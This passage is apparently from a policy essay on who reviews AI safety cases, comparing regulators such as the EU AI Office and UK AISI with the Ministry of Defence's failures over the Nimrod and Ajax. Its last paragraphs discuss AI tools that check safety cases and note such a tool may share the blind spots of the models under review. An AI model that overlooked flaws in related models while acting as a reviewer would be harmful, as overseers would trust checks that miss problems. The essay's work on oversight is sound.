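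The value of an AI safety case therefore depends partly on who reads it. Writing one could be worthwhile for a company's own engineers even if regulators never see it, because Lord Cullen originally intended safety cases to help operators satisfy themselves that their operations were safe. But a safety case that government officials can't challenge may be less useful to them than a few tests they can run.

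### How far the comparison with defence goes

A regulator that reads a developer's test scores is relying on the developer much as DE&S relied on the Ajax manufacturer's calculator. The AI Office is better placed than DE&S was because its right of access to models lets officials take their own measurements. That right is of little use, however, if too few officials have time to exercise it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

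Industry also attracts experts in both fields, and the pay gap is far larger in AI. Some people have moved the other way. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for UK AISI, Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI, and Simon Möller joined the AI Office from Google. They bring recent knowledge of how developers work, which career officials would find hard to acquire. That knowledge will become outdated quickly unless they keep testing models or the institutes keep recruiting.

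The comparison with the MoD is weaker on the science, because some of the knowledge needed to judge an AI safety case does not exist anywhere. The MoD had too few people who understood hot ducts and fuel leaks, but such people existed, and any of them could have explained why the Nimrod was dangerous. UK AISI says AI developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. A government that hired the developers' best researchers would be better at recognising a poor argument, but it still would not know how to prove that a model is safe.

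Unlike the RAF, which lost its senior engineers, governments never had AI reviewers, so they have no former system to restore and no retired chief engineer to consult. But they are adding staff, whereas the MoD was cutting them, and the gap in experience may be easier to close. A submarine designer may need ten years of practice before leading a review, but large language models are too new for anyone to have 20 years' experience of testing them. UK AISI became one of the leading teams in its field within about two years.

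Reviewers of AI safety cases will sometimes get evidence of their mistakes sooner than reviewers of aircraft do. A flaw in an aircraft may stay hidden for decades, whereas OpenAI discovered the faults in its long-running model during limited use by its own staff. Common failures show up quickly when many people use a model every day. Rare and catastrophic ones may not, and for these a reviewer is no better off than the Nimrod team, which took 30 years of service as proof that the aircraft was safe.

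AI may also help reviewers check safety cases. A model could read thousands of pages of test records in minutes, list every hazard the developer had left open, and compare each claim with the evidence cited for it. Such a tool would have found the Nimrod's open hazards at once. A small office could then spend its experts' time on harder questions, such as whether the testers had made a serious effort.

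But the best tools come from the companies whose safety cases the office would be reviewing. A model may overlook the same problems as closely related models, and an official who can't judge its answer is in the same position as one who can't judge a consultant's. The office could test a tool by planting known errors in old safety cases and recording how many it finds. This would give the office at least a rough idea of how much the tool misses, which DE&S didn't have for the Ajax calculator when the trials began.
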